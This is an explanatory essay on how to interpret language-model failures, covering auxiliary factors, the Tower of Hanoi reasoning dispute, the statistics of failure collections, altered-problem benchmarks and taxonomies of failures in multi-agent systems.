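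Researchers who study language models often warn that good performance may not show competence, as with Clever Hans. Millière and Rathkopf argue that these researchers seldom warn that poor performance may not show a lack of competence. They call the assumption that a failure always means a missing competence "auxiliary oversight", and count it as an anthropocentric bias, which means judging a model by human standards without good reason to think they fit. A step that people find trivial may be hard for a model, and an evaluator who has only people in mind may not notice that the test includes it.

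Unequal test conditions can have the same effect. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

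The other bias the paper describes, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the tendency to dismiss a model's successes because it achieves them differently from people. A model with its own general method of addition can add, even if no person adds that way. This argument doesn't apply to the rule about colour numbers that Claude gave for one ConceptARC puzzle, because that rule isn't general.

### Demands, limits and interference

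Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models: task demands, limits on computation, and interference between mechanisms.

A task demand is anything a test requires beyond the competence the evaluator wants to measure. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet". A researcher can compare the probabilities a model gives to "is" and "are" as the next word, or ask the model which is more likely. Only asking requires the model to answer a question about language. In tests of six models, all from 2022 or earlier, reading the probabilities usually gave results at least as good as asking did. Hu and Levy conclude that wrong answers to questions about grammar are not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

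The same objection applies to the puzzles with made-up alphabets, on which GPT models did much worse than people. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that these puzzles also require counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet, and that the models counted badly unless they could run a program. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go. If Webb and colleagues are right, the models' scores dropped because they count badly, and the drop doesn't show how well they handle analogies.

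An ordinary language model does only a limited amount of calculation before each token, so it can fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out its working. An experimental model called Huginn-0125 shows the same effect without written working, because it can repeat an internal calculation many times before it chooses a word. In one test, it had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. With the same training and the same question, the model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

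Interference happens when one process inside a model disrupts another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count restarts after a fixed number. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept spoiling its results on new sums until further training removed them. An evaluator who tested it before then would have seen poor scores even though the network already contained a working method. Finding this kind of factor directly requires looking inside the model, which outsiders usually can't do with commercial models.

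### Letters and pictures

Many people have shared chatbots' wrong answers to the question of how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". A child can count the three letters, but a model receives text as tokens rather than letters. Grzankowski and colleagues note that "strawberry" may reach it as "str", "aw" and "berry", and they compare the failure to a limit of perception. A model can learn how tokens are spelled from its training text, so tokens make the task harder but not impossible. To test whether tokens caused a particular failure, an evaluator can put spaces between the letters, so that each letter is likely to become a separate token. If the model still miscounts, the error has another cause.

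Perception can also explain failures on picture puzzles meant to test reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of puzzles similar to ARC. In the ordinary test, the model received all the pictures in a puzzle and had to find the rule. In a second version, a model first described each picture in words without seeing the others, so the descriptions couldn't reveal the pattern connecting them. The solver then received these descriptions along with the pictures.

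The table shows the success rates when the same model did both jobs, and how the researchers classified the errors in samples of 50 Mini-ARC, 100 Bongard-LOGO and 50 ACRE puzzles.

| Puzzles (model) | Solved without, then with, descriptions | Perception errors without, then with | Reasoning errors without, then with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC (GPT-4o) | 8%, 20% | 39, 24 | 5, 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO (GPT-4o) | 62%, 73% | 32, 13 | 6, 14 |
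| ACRE (LLaVA-1.5) | 22%, 34.5% | 32, 25 | 6, 7 |

Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of the failures to perception. Their most persuasive result comes from giving the weaker model, LLaVA-1.5, descriptions written by the stronger GPT-4o. LLaVA-1.5 still did the reasoning, but its success rate on ACRE rose to 82.5%, compared with 93% for GPT-4o alone. The better descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models.

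The 80% figure probably overstates the role of perception. The researchers attributed each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so when a model misread a picture and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts only as a perception error. This seems to have happened often, because reasoning errors in the table doubled from 17 to 34 once descriptions had removed many of the perception errors. On Mini-ARC, the model still failed four puzzles in five. GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are also old models. Judging by the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues set in 2026, perception is still a weak point in newer models, but the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

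### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about what failures show began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). *The Illusion of Thinking* used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A tower of *n* discs takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two groups of checkers and restacking blocks.

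The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. As the puzzles grew, accuracy fell and then collapsed to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse came at around eight discs. On River Crossing, it mostly came at three pairs of people, a version that takes only 11 moves. Near the collapse, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack general problem-solving abilities and that current methods may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

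Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he wrote largely with Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments. One of his objections was that the models ran out of tokens. By his estimate, a move takes about ten tokens, so listing every move for 13 discs would take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that most of the models were allowed. The revised version of the Apple study leaves out towers of more than 12 discs.

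But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens for the final list. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models stop early to keep their answers short. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain an incomplete list, but not an illegal move near the beginning.

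A later paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting closer to the solution. The Apple researchers were therefore right that the output limit didn't cause the collapse at eight discs.

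They also addressed the suggestion that randomness in choosing tokens caused the failure, because even rare errors add up in a long answer. With the randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight discs, a size at which it had solved 18.2% of the puzzles with the randomness on.

Lawsen was right that the original study had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot get across if the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles, but replied that the models had mostly failed even with three pairs, where a solution exists.

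Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only River Crossing puzzles that have solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. They attribute the earlier failures to puzzles that had no solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini also found the puzzles with a boat for two easy, including the solvable three-pair puzzle that the Apple study's models had failed. The change of model probably also mattered.

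The puzzle with 100 pairs is also easier than it sounds. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the solver repeats this until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings and no search. Gemini had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. This supports another of Lawsen's points, that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Apple results support it too, since models made around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training.

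The two sides also disagreed about what the test should measure. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They were very accurate, though he ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the method, perhaps from memory, since programs for this puzzle are common online, but not that they could carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing programs would defeat the purpose of the test, just as allowing software would in an exam on integration by hand. That is a fair defence, but it means the result is only about carrying out long procedures by hand, which is one part of reasoning.

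Shojaee and colleagues' main evidence that the models had trouble carrying out steps is that giving them a written procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Critics objected that the models already knew the procedure, so Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with the checkers puzzle, and again the procedure made little difference. The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the checkers procedure is a search by trial and error, and a model that followed it faithfully would still have to try wrong moves and undo them.

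Reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out the moves for a Tower of Hanoi with eight or more discs, even when the answer fit comfortably within their output limit. That result still stands after these exchanges, but the inference from it to "fundamental barriers" is much less secure. The puzzles are a narrow sample of reasoning, as the Apple researchers acknowledge, and a system built from language models has since completed a Tower of Hanoi of more than a million moves.

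### When an excuse is legitimate

The dispute also shows a danger in explaining failures by auxiliary factors, because a defender of a model can always suggest another one. If no failure could count against the claim that a model has a capability, nobody can test that claim. When the token limit turned out not to explain the collapse, Lawsen proposed that the models might be responding to a limit they merely perceived. Evaluators can measure a real limit, but it is much harder to show that a perceived limit exists without pointing to the failures it is supposed to explain.

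A factor legitimately excuses a failure when it meets two conditions. Someone must be able to show, without relying on the failure, that the factor was present, for example by counting the tokens an answer needs. Removing the factor must also restore success, without giving away the answer or doing the part of the task under test.

Poor perception largely explains the failures on ACRE, where better image descriptions raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 22% to 82.5%. It explains much less on Mini-ARC, where the success rate reached only 20%, although GPT-4o wrote those descriptions itself and may have misread the pictures again. Output limits don't explain the failures on eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, because Gemini kept failing when it had to write only a few moves at a time. The impossible River Crossing puzzles don't need the second check, since no solver could have solved them.

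An excuse that passes both checks narrows the claim. Someone who blames perception for LLaVA-1.5's failures can claim only that it can solve most ACRE puzzles when a better model describes the pictures. That may satisfy researchers who want to know whether it can reason, but it won't satisfy a customer who needs a program that can deal with pictures.

### Repeated failures of one kind

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that failures like those in the Apple study point to a limit in how language models work. He has written since 1998 that neural networks, which include language models, generalise well to cases similar to their training data but tend to break down on cases outside it. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he describes the failures as the latest example of this weakness. He finds it embarrassing that the models can't reliably solve a puzzle that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon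 solved by computer in 1957.

Marcus reports a related argument from Subbarao Kambhampati, that the reasoning models write out doesn't always match what they do and can look correct when the final answer is wrong. Kambhampati had already found a problem like the one in the Apple study in o1, an earlier reasoning model from OpenAI. He told Marcus that these models don't reliably learn any single algorithm. He thinks they learn to approximate the steps of one over longer and longer stretches. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple researchers, told Marcus that the argument was never that people have no limits. He was persuaded by the models' failure to do better when they only had to follow given steps.

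Repeated failures are harder to excuse than a single one if the conditions vary. If five failures each had an independent excuse with an even chance of being right, all five excuses would be right only about 3% of the time. But one excuse may cover every failure if the tests all share some factor other than the ability being tested. The Apple puzzles varied in their rules and solution length, but they all required a complete, error-free list of moves. Failures on them are therefore better evidence of trouble with long, exact answers than of trouble with reasoning in general.

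People also make systematic errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this with models' mistakes on an old riddle, in which a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models have given it even for versions in which the surgeon is a man. Nobody concludes from the Moses question that people can't reason, but Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability.

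Marcus concedes that many people go wrong with eight discs, but he argues that people often fail because they run out of memory, which a machine with gigabytes of it shouldn't do, and that computers ought to be more reliable than people. The point about memory has some force, because a model can write down where every disc is after each move. Unreliability is a good reason not to trust such a model with a long, exact procedure, but it doesn't show that the model can't reason, just as the same mistakes don't show that people can't.

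Later results fit Kambhampati's description fairly well. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 their problems about people in a line, with up to 1,024 people. In the original wording, it answered 77.1% correctly without written reasoning and 99.9% with its reasoning set to high. With 2,048 people and the same high setting, it answered 94.0% correctly in the original wording but only 65.0% in the equivalent wording, and none of its answers were cut short. More reasoning seems to have let the model handle larger problems before it began to fail, but did not prevent failure. The largest problems were also presented differently, so their length may not be the only cause.

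Marcus's broader conclusion has held up less well. He expected language models to remain useful over the next decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing, but thought models like Claude or o3 were very unlikely to lead to general intelligence. He didn't mention mathematical research, where Levent Alpöge used a later Claude model to find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The discovery doesn't settle whether such models will lead to general intelligence, but nobody could have predicted it from the earlier models' trouble with eight discs.

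## What a collection of counterexamples can establish

A long list of failures makes it unlikely that every one was a fluke. But it doesn't show how often a system fails, because that also depends on how many times the system succeeded, and lists of failures seldom record successes.

### Failures without a denominator

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts. Fifty published failures give a rate of 5% if people tried a thousand cases and 0.005% if they tried a million, but the list looks the same either way. Adding another fifty failures doesn't help determine the rate, because people may have searched for twice as long.

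Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed 16 AI failures from 1959 to 2016. Ten are from the last two years of that period, and they describe the trend as exponential. But the number of AI systems in use and press interest in them also grew, so the list could have lengthened even if each system had become more reliable. They included only the first case of each kind of failure and note that the list could grow "almost infinitely". The list includes a Go program that lost a game in 2016, while the paper's list of AI achievements includes a Go program that beat the world champion that year.

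People who publish failures have usually gone looking for them. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the psychologist Tomer Ullman rewrote stories until a language model misunderstood them. He writes that he does not describe every case he tried. His examples can show that a failure exists, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

Lists also count near-duplicates several times. A hundred screenshots of a chatbot miscounting the letters in "strawberry" are closer to one finding than to a hundred. This also happens in formal tests. In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B school mathematics problems made by putting different names and numbers into 100 outlines. The 720 wrong answers they analysed in one part of the study came from only 37 outlines.

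Statisticians correct for this by estimating how many independent problems a set is equivalent to. If *n* problems come in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, the set is equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent problems. With 5,000 problems in groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 196 independent problems. Qu and Gomes average the results for each outline first, then base their margins of error on the number of outlines.

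### What a clean record shows

A record with no failures does come with a denominator, so it sets a limit on the failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure put the rate below about 3%, and a thousand put it below about 0.3%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

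The trials must be independent and must come from the cases that the claim is about. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes an experiment in which six models answered five letter-counting questions 100 times each. With its reasoning switched off, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right all 100 times on two of the questions, but only nine times on another. Someone who had repeated just one of the two easy questions would have put the failure rate below 3%, which is correct for that question but far too low for letter counting in general.

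### Turning a list into a test

To measure a failure rate, researchers need to draw test items from a defined set of cases, called a sampling frame, and report the successes as well as the failures. To find out which feature of a question causes failures, they need minimal pairs, which are items that differ only in that feature. Before they call the result a weakness of the model, they should give the same items to people under the same conditions, in case the questions are hard or badly written.

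Three well-known sets of altered problems meet these requirements to different degrees.

### Irrelevant clauses in school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 100 questions from the test set of GSM-8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. They turned each question into a template and generated 50 versions with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals, possibly because the originals were in their training text. These drops are weak evidence, because other researchers objected to the statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

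The second experiment had a much larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues added to each problem a clause that looked relevant but didn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

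| Model | Correct without the clause | Correct with the clause |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and do not reason. They remark that a change of names would not confuse a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, but they did not measure this. Human scores would have been useful, because some of the added clauses could mislead people too. In one problem, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items and answered $39 instead of $60. A person might do the same, since a condition attached to a question usually matters.

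Adding a clause also makes a problem longer and often adds another number, so the pairs are not quite minimal. Apple never released the altered problems, so Qu and Gomes built their own set. As a control, they wrote a neutral clause for each distracting one, of the same length and with the same number. They analysed 346 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B solved the neutral version but failed the distracting one, which suggests that the meaning of the clause caused the failures. The model solved about 95% of the problems without any added clause and appears to have solved at most 86% with the distracting one.

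That drop is smaller than GPT-4o's, although the clauses were different. Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024 and is well behind today's best models. The closest evidence on today's best models comes from Kelly and colleagues' elementary questions. The top models did worse when they also had to get repeats and close variants right, so small changes still seem to cause some errors, though these questions did not test the effect of irrelevant clauses.

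### Analogies in altered alphabets

The puzzles with made-up alphabets come from *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024). For a proper human comparison, Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people online, who each solved 14 problems. They also checked that the models could name the next letter in an altered alphabet.

On the simplest problems, averaged over ordinary and altered alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. On problems with one added complication, such as applying a change in letters to a row of numbers, people got 35.8% right and GPT-3 33.3%. Without the human scores, a critic could have published hundreds of GPT-3's failures on these harder problems as evidence of a weakness specific to the model, even though people failed nearly as often.

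Lewis and Mitchell also tested puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits. When they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, GPT-4's score fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions, so misreading the layout doesn't explain the drop. Replacing the digits with symbols barely changed its score. Minimal pairs like these show which changes affect a model's performance, and these changes aren't always the ones a person would expect.

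The conditions differed because people practised on one problem and saw its solution, while the models had no such practice. Hodel and West, who had tried similar puzzles on GPT-3 in *Response* (2023), used human results more cautiously, only to check that the problems were valid.

Taylor Webb and colleagues attributed the models' failures on altered alphabets to poor counting. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they reported that GPT-4 reached roughly human level on these alphabets when it could run a program to count. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models for future work. Current models can write out their working and often run programs, so they may well do better.

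### Altered stories about false beliefs

Ullman's stories test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Michal Kosinski had reported that GPT-3.5 passed standard tests of this ability about as well as nine-year-old children. In one test, Sam finds a bag that is labeled "chocolate" but contains popcorn, and she can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to the correct continuation, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

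Ullman then changed the story so that Sam should no longer believe the bag held chocolate. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, John leaves a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thought the cat was, the model gave "basket" a probability of 99%.

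Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, he says, nobody should report that it is over 99% successful at multiplication, because it has probably memorised the small ones. This is a good argument against the claim that a model has a general method. The failures are a weaker guide to how often the model will misunderstand an ordinary story, because Ullman chose the alterations to cause trouble. Small changes to a prompt could also change the result. An earlier version of his paper reported a failure that disappeared when he removed an accidental double space from the prompt.

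Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later altered Ullman's transparent-container story a little at a time. They found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a clear container will recognise what is in it. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), stating such implications outright removes many of the errors.

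Newer models pass most of the tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses 14 new stories based on seven of Ullman's alterations, because the originals might be in the models' training text. Claude with its reasoning switched on got full marks on ten of the stories, and GPT-5, DeepSeek's R1 and Grok-3-mini made only a few mistakes on the same ten. In the other four, someone moves an object that stays in plain view. Every model scored zero on these except GPT-5, which earned half marks on two.

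De Haan and colleagues suggest that these four stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. Some of the errors may have a simpler explanation. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would come back and look on the chest. A person who imagined Adu walking straight to where he left the flower might say the same. Giving the same stories to people would show whether the expected answer is as obvious as it seems.

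### How known failures go out of date

Ullman compares testing language models to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth had to fill a leaking basin, because by the time someone shows that one model lacks an ability, people are claiming that a new model has it.

The statistician Andrew Gelman describes the same pattern in *Retroactively Validated Hype*: a company claims its AI can do something it can't, and a year later the AI can do it, or something like it. His post discusses failures collected by the economist Gary Smith. In one, a user told OpenAI's o1 about a version of chess in which knights and bishops swap both their starting squares and their moves. This is ordinary chess with two pieces renamed, but o1 praised the complexity the change added. Readers later tried the question on newer models. GPT-5.2 with reasoning identified the trick immediately. Gemini 3 failed in fast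 mode but identified its mistake when the reader switched to reasoning mode.

One reader pointed out that the example used in these retests was already on the internet, so a model could have been trained on the solution or found it by searching. Developers can also train a model on a failure that has embarrassed them. Gelman thinks they aim for more general improvements than a patch for one question. Another reader objected that nobody can edit one answer in a language model without affecting others. The difference between a patch and a general improvement is therefore one of degree, but it matters a great deal for testing.

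Suppose a model that counts letters badly gets "strawberry" right one time in ten, and a model that counts well almost always gets it right. A correct answer is then about ten times as likely from the good counter. If developers train both models on "strawberry", both will almost always answer correctly, and the question will no longer distinguish them. It was useful only because performance on it indicated performance on many other words, and after this training the bad counter may still fail on those.

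Evaluators can test whether the weakness itself is gone by writing new questions of the same kind, as de Haan and colleagues did. They can also change something that a patch would not affect, such as the reasoning setting. In the letter-counting experiment, the six models together answered 80.3% of questions correctly with reasoning off and 99.3% with reasoning set to high, and no model did worse on any question at the higher setting. The questions were the same in both conditions, so prior training on particular words can't easily explain the gain, and reasoning seems to have helped with the counting itself.

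### The case against silly answers, and for collecting them

Some researchers would prefer their colleagues to stop using these examples. Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, discusses what he calls "stupid AI answers", such as the advice to eat one small rock a day. He argues that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something funny to share, so the wrong answer is the correct one in this setting. Google said that practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread.

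Sarkar gives four reasons for keeping such answers out of research papers and talks, unless they are themselves the subject of study. They take up space that could be used to discuss genuine harms, and they make serious examples beside them look frivolous. They also associate the search for failures with mischief, when more systematic methods exist. Finally, he says, calling them failures takes them out of context.

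The first three reasons are good advice about how to present research. The fourth is less convincing. The user's motive affects how often a question comes up, but a search engine that repeats a joke from a satirical website as fact has still failed to give true information. It might also repeat a joke that is harder to recognise, and Sarkar accepts that less obvious absurdities can mislead people who are really looking for information.

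The best reason to collect odd failures is that they reveal problems that test designers didn't imagine and so couldn't include in their sampling frame. In one example from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list, a user told a digital assistant to "call me an ambulance", and it began to address the user as "Ambulance". Few testers would have thought to check for that. Users also try far more cases than any test can. A system that never failed in 10,000 trials could still fail in 0.03% of cases, which would be 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

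Lewis and Mitchell show how to follow up such a discovery. In the detailed results of an earlier study, they noticed that GPT-4 had picked the better of two analogous stories 16 times out of 18 when that story came first, but only 11 out of 18 when it came second. Because this could have been chance, they gave the same stories to GPT-4 and to 245 people, in both orders, and found that order strongly affected GPT-4's choices but not people's.

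## How failure taxonomies are built and how reliable they are

Researchers who collect many failures usually sort them into categories so that they can count the failures in each, compare models and decide what to fix first. The counts mean little unless different people would put the same failure in the same category. Often they wouldn't, partly because the same failure can sensibly be sorted in several ways.

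### Four ways to sort one failure

Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested small Polish language models on tasks that require tools, such as a weather forecast and a temperature converter. To use a tool, a model has to write "call_tool" in one field of a message and the tool's name in another. On some tasks, Bielik-Minitron-7B made two correct calls but then put the third tool's name in the wrong field. The program that runs the tools rejected the message, so the task failed.

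| Sorted by | Category for this failure |
|---|---|
| Symptom | A required step is missing |
| Supposed cause | The model loses the message format when a third tool comes in |
| Place in the system | Messages between the model and the program that runs its tools |
| Remedy | Failures that a format-correcting program can fix |

People agree most easily on labels based on symptoms, because anyone can see a symptom in the record. But a symptom doesn't show what to change, since a model that forgot a step can show the same symptom as a model with a different fault. An engineer can test a label based on a remedy by applying the remedy. When Prejzner added a program that rewrites the faulty message, five of the six failed tasks in one set succeeded, although those six tasks used only three different prompts.

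Sorting failures by where they occur helps engineers see where to look. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a taxonomy by Greyling that divides the harness, the software connecting a model to its tools, into four layers and assigns each failure to the layer that needs repair. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several agents work together, covers taxonomies that sort failures by system structure, stage of work and chain of causes.

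Some taxonomies mix symptoms with supposed causes. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) lists six failure modes, including the symptom "hallucination", in which a model confidently gives false information, and the supposed cause "knowledge gap", in which it lacks a fact it needs. A model that doesn't know a date and invents one fits both.

### Causes that a taxonomy takes for granted

A taxonomy can sort failures by cause only if someone has found the causes. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts published failures along two axes, the type of reasoning and the type of failure. The reasoning can be embodied (about the physical world), informal (such as everyday and social judgement) or formal (such as logic, mathematics and code). "Fundamental" failures come from the way language models are built and affect many tasks, "limitations" appear in particular areas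 of use, and "robustness" problems appear when small changes to a question change the result.

The categories on the second axis overlap because one is defined by cause, one by area of use and one by symptom. Song and colleagues class cognitive biases as fundamental failures but add that these biases show up as robustness problems. They class failures of theory of mind as limitations but trace them partly to the models' architecture, which they usually treat as the sign of a fundamental failure.

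The survey also discusses "root causes" for each kind of failure. It attributes cognitive biases, such as favouring whatever comes first in a list, to biased human writing in the training text, a design in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, and training on the ratings of biased people. These explanations are plausible, but Song and colleagues take them from other papers and don't test them. When discussing cognitive and social failures, they also don't consistently separate causes that researchers have tested by experiment from those only suggested.

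At least one suggested cause looks too simple. Song and colleagues attribute poor theory of mind partly to the models' lack of bodily experience. But Claude, which has no more bodily experience than GPT-3.5 had, got full marks on ten of the 14 altered stories by de Haan and colleagues. Lacking a body may make such stories harder to learn, but it can't alone explain why earlier models failed them.

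### From transcripts to categories

People who build a taxonomy from scratch usually start with traces, which are full records of what a system wrote and did. They write a short description, called a code, of each failure, and merge codes that describe the same thing. Several people then label the same traces separately. If they disagree too often, they revise the categories and label the traces again. Reading thousands of traces takes too long, so they give the definitions to a language model, called a judge, to label the rest.

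In 2025, Mert Cemri and others built MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, in this way. It covers systems in which several agents with different roles work on one task. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports that they analysed more than 200 traces from seven such systems and identified 14 failure modes in three groups. Poor specifications, such as ambiguous prompts, accounted for 41.77% of the failures, poor coordination between agents for 36.94%, and inadequate checking of the work for 21.30%.

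Three annotators separately labelled 15 of the traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This is high agreement, but 15 traces is a small sample for 14 failure modes, and the rarer modes can't have come up often.

High agreement also doesn't show that the list is complete, and MAST's developers don't claim it is. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to fit three failures by groups of agents into MAST. In one, pressure to agree silenced a minority of agents who were right, which is a coordination failure. In another, later agents accepted thin evidence from earlier ones and gave a confident probability, which is a checking failure. In the third, the agents settled on a midpoint between their views, which didn't fit any single failure mode cleanly.

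### A taxonomy for each system

The group behind MAST now argues that no fixed list of failures can be enough. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a failure that a general list is unlikely to include, in which a science agent's calculations are consistent but break a law of physics. The group's program, AdaMAST, uses language models to build a new taxonomy from each system's traces, without human labelling.

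AdaMAST sorts failures by where someone should intervene. The remedy may be to repair the software around the agents, change one agent's role, or supply knowledge of the subject. Across 203 recorded runs of AdaMAST, the median draft taxonomy had 24 codes and the median final version had 20.

Before anyone uses a taxonomy, four language models test it on five traces. If their agreement, measured by kappa, is below 0.75, the program merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds. Cemri and colleagues state that passing this test shows that annotators can apply the taxonomy consistently, not that its codes are correct. The test is fairly lenient because the four models first agree on which errors a trace contains, kappa measures their agreement on the three broad areas rather than on individual codes, and a borderline taxonomy gets several chances to pass.

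To check AdaMAST's codes against outside labels, Cemri and colleagues used 117 traces that four software experts had labelled with 20 handwritten categories. Four language models labelled the same traces, and the researchers grouped all the labels into three broad areas before comparing them. The models agreed with the experts more when they used AdaMAST's codes (kappa 0.682) than when they used the experts' own categories (0.516). But these figures count a failure if any one of the four models reported it. When at least two had to report it, the kappa for AdaMAST's codes fell to 0.500, and when three had to, it fell to 0.307. When the models also quoted their evidence and discussed it, the kappas were higher and fell less, at 0.761, 0.725 and 0.645 for the same three thresholds.

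Taxonomies built for different subjects had little in common. For an average pair, only 14% of the codes that appeared in either taxonomy appeared in both. Cemri and colleagues take this as a sign that AdaMAST adapts to each system. It could also mean that the program produces different codes each time it runs. Building two taxonomies from separate traces of the same system would test this.

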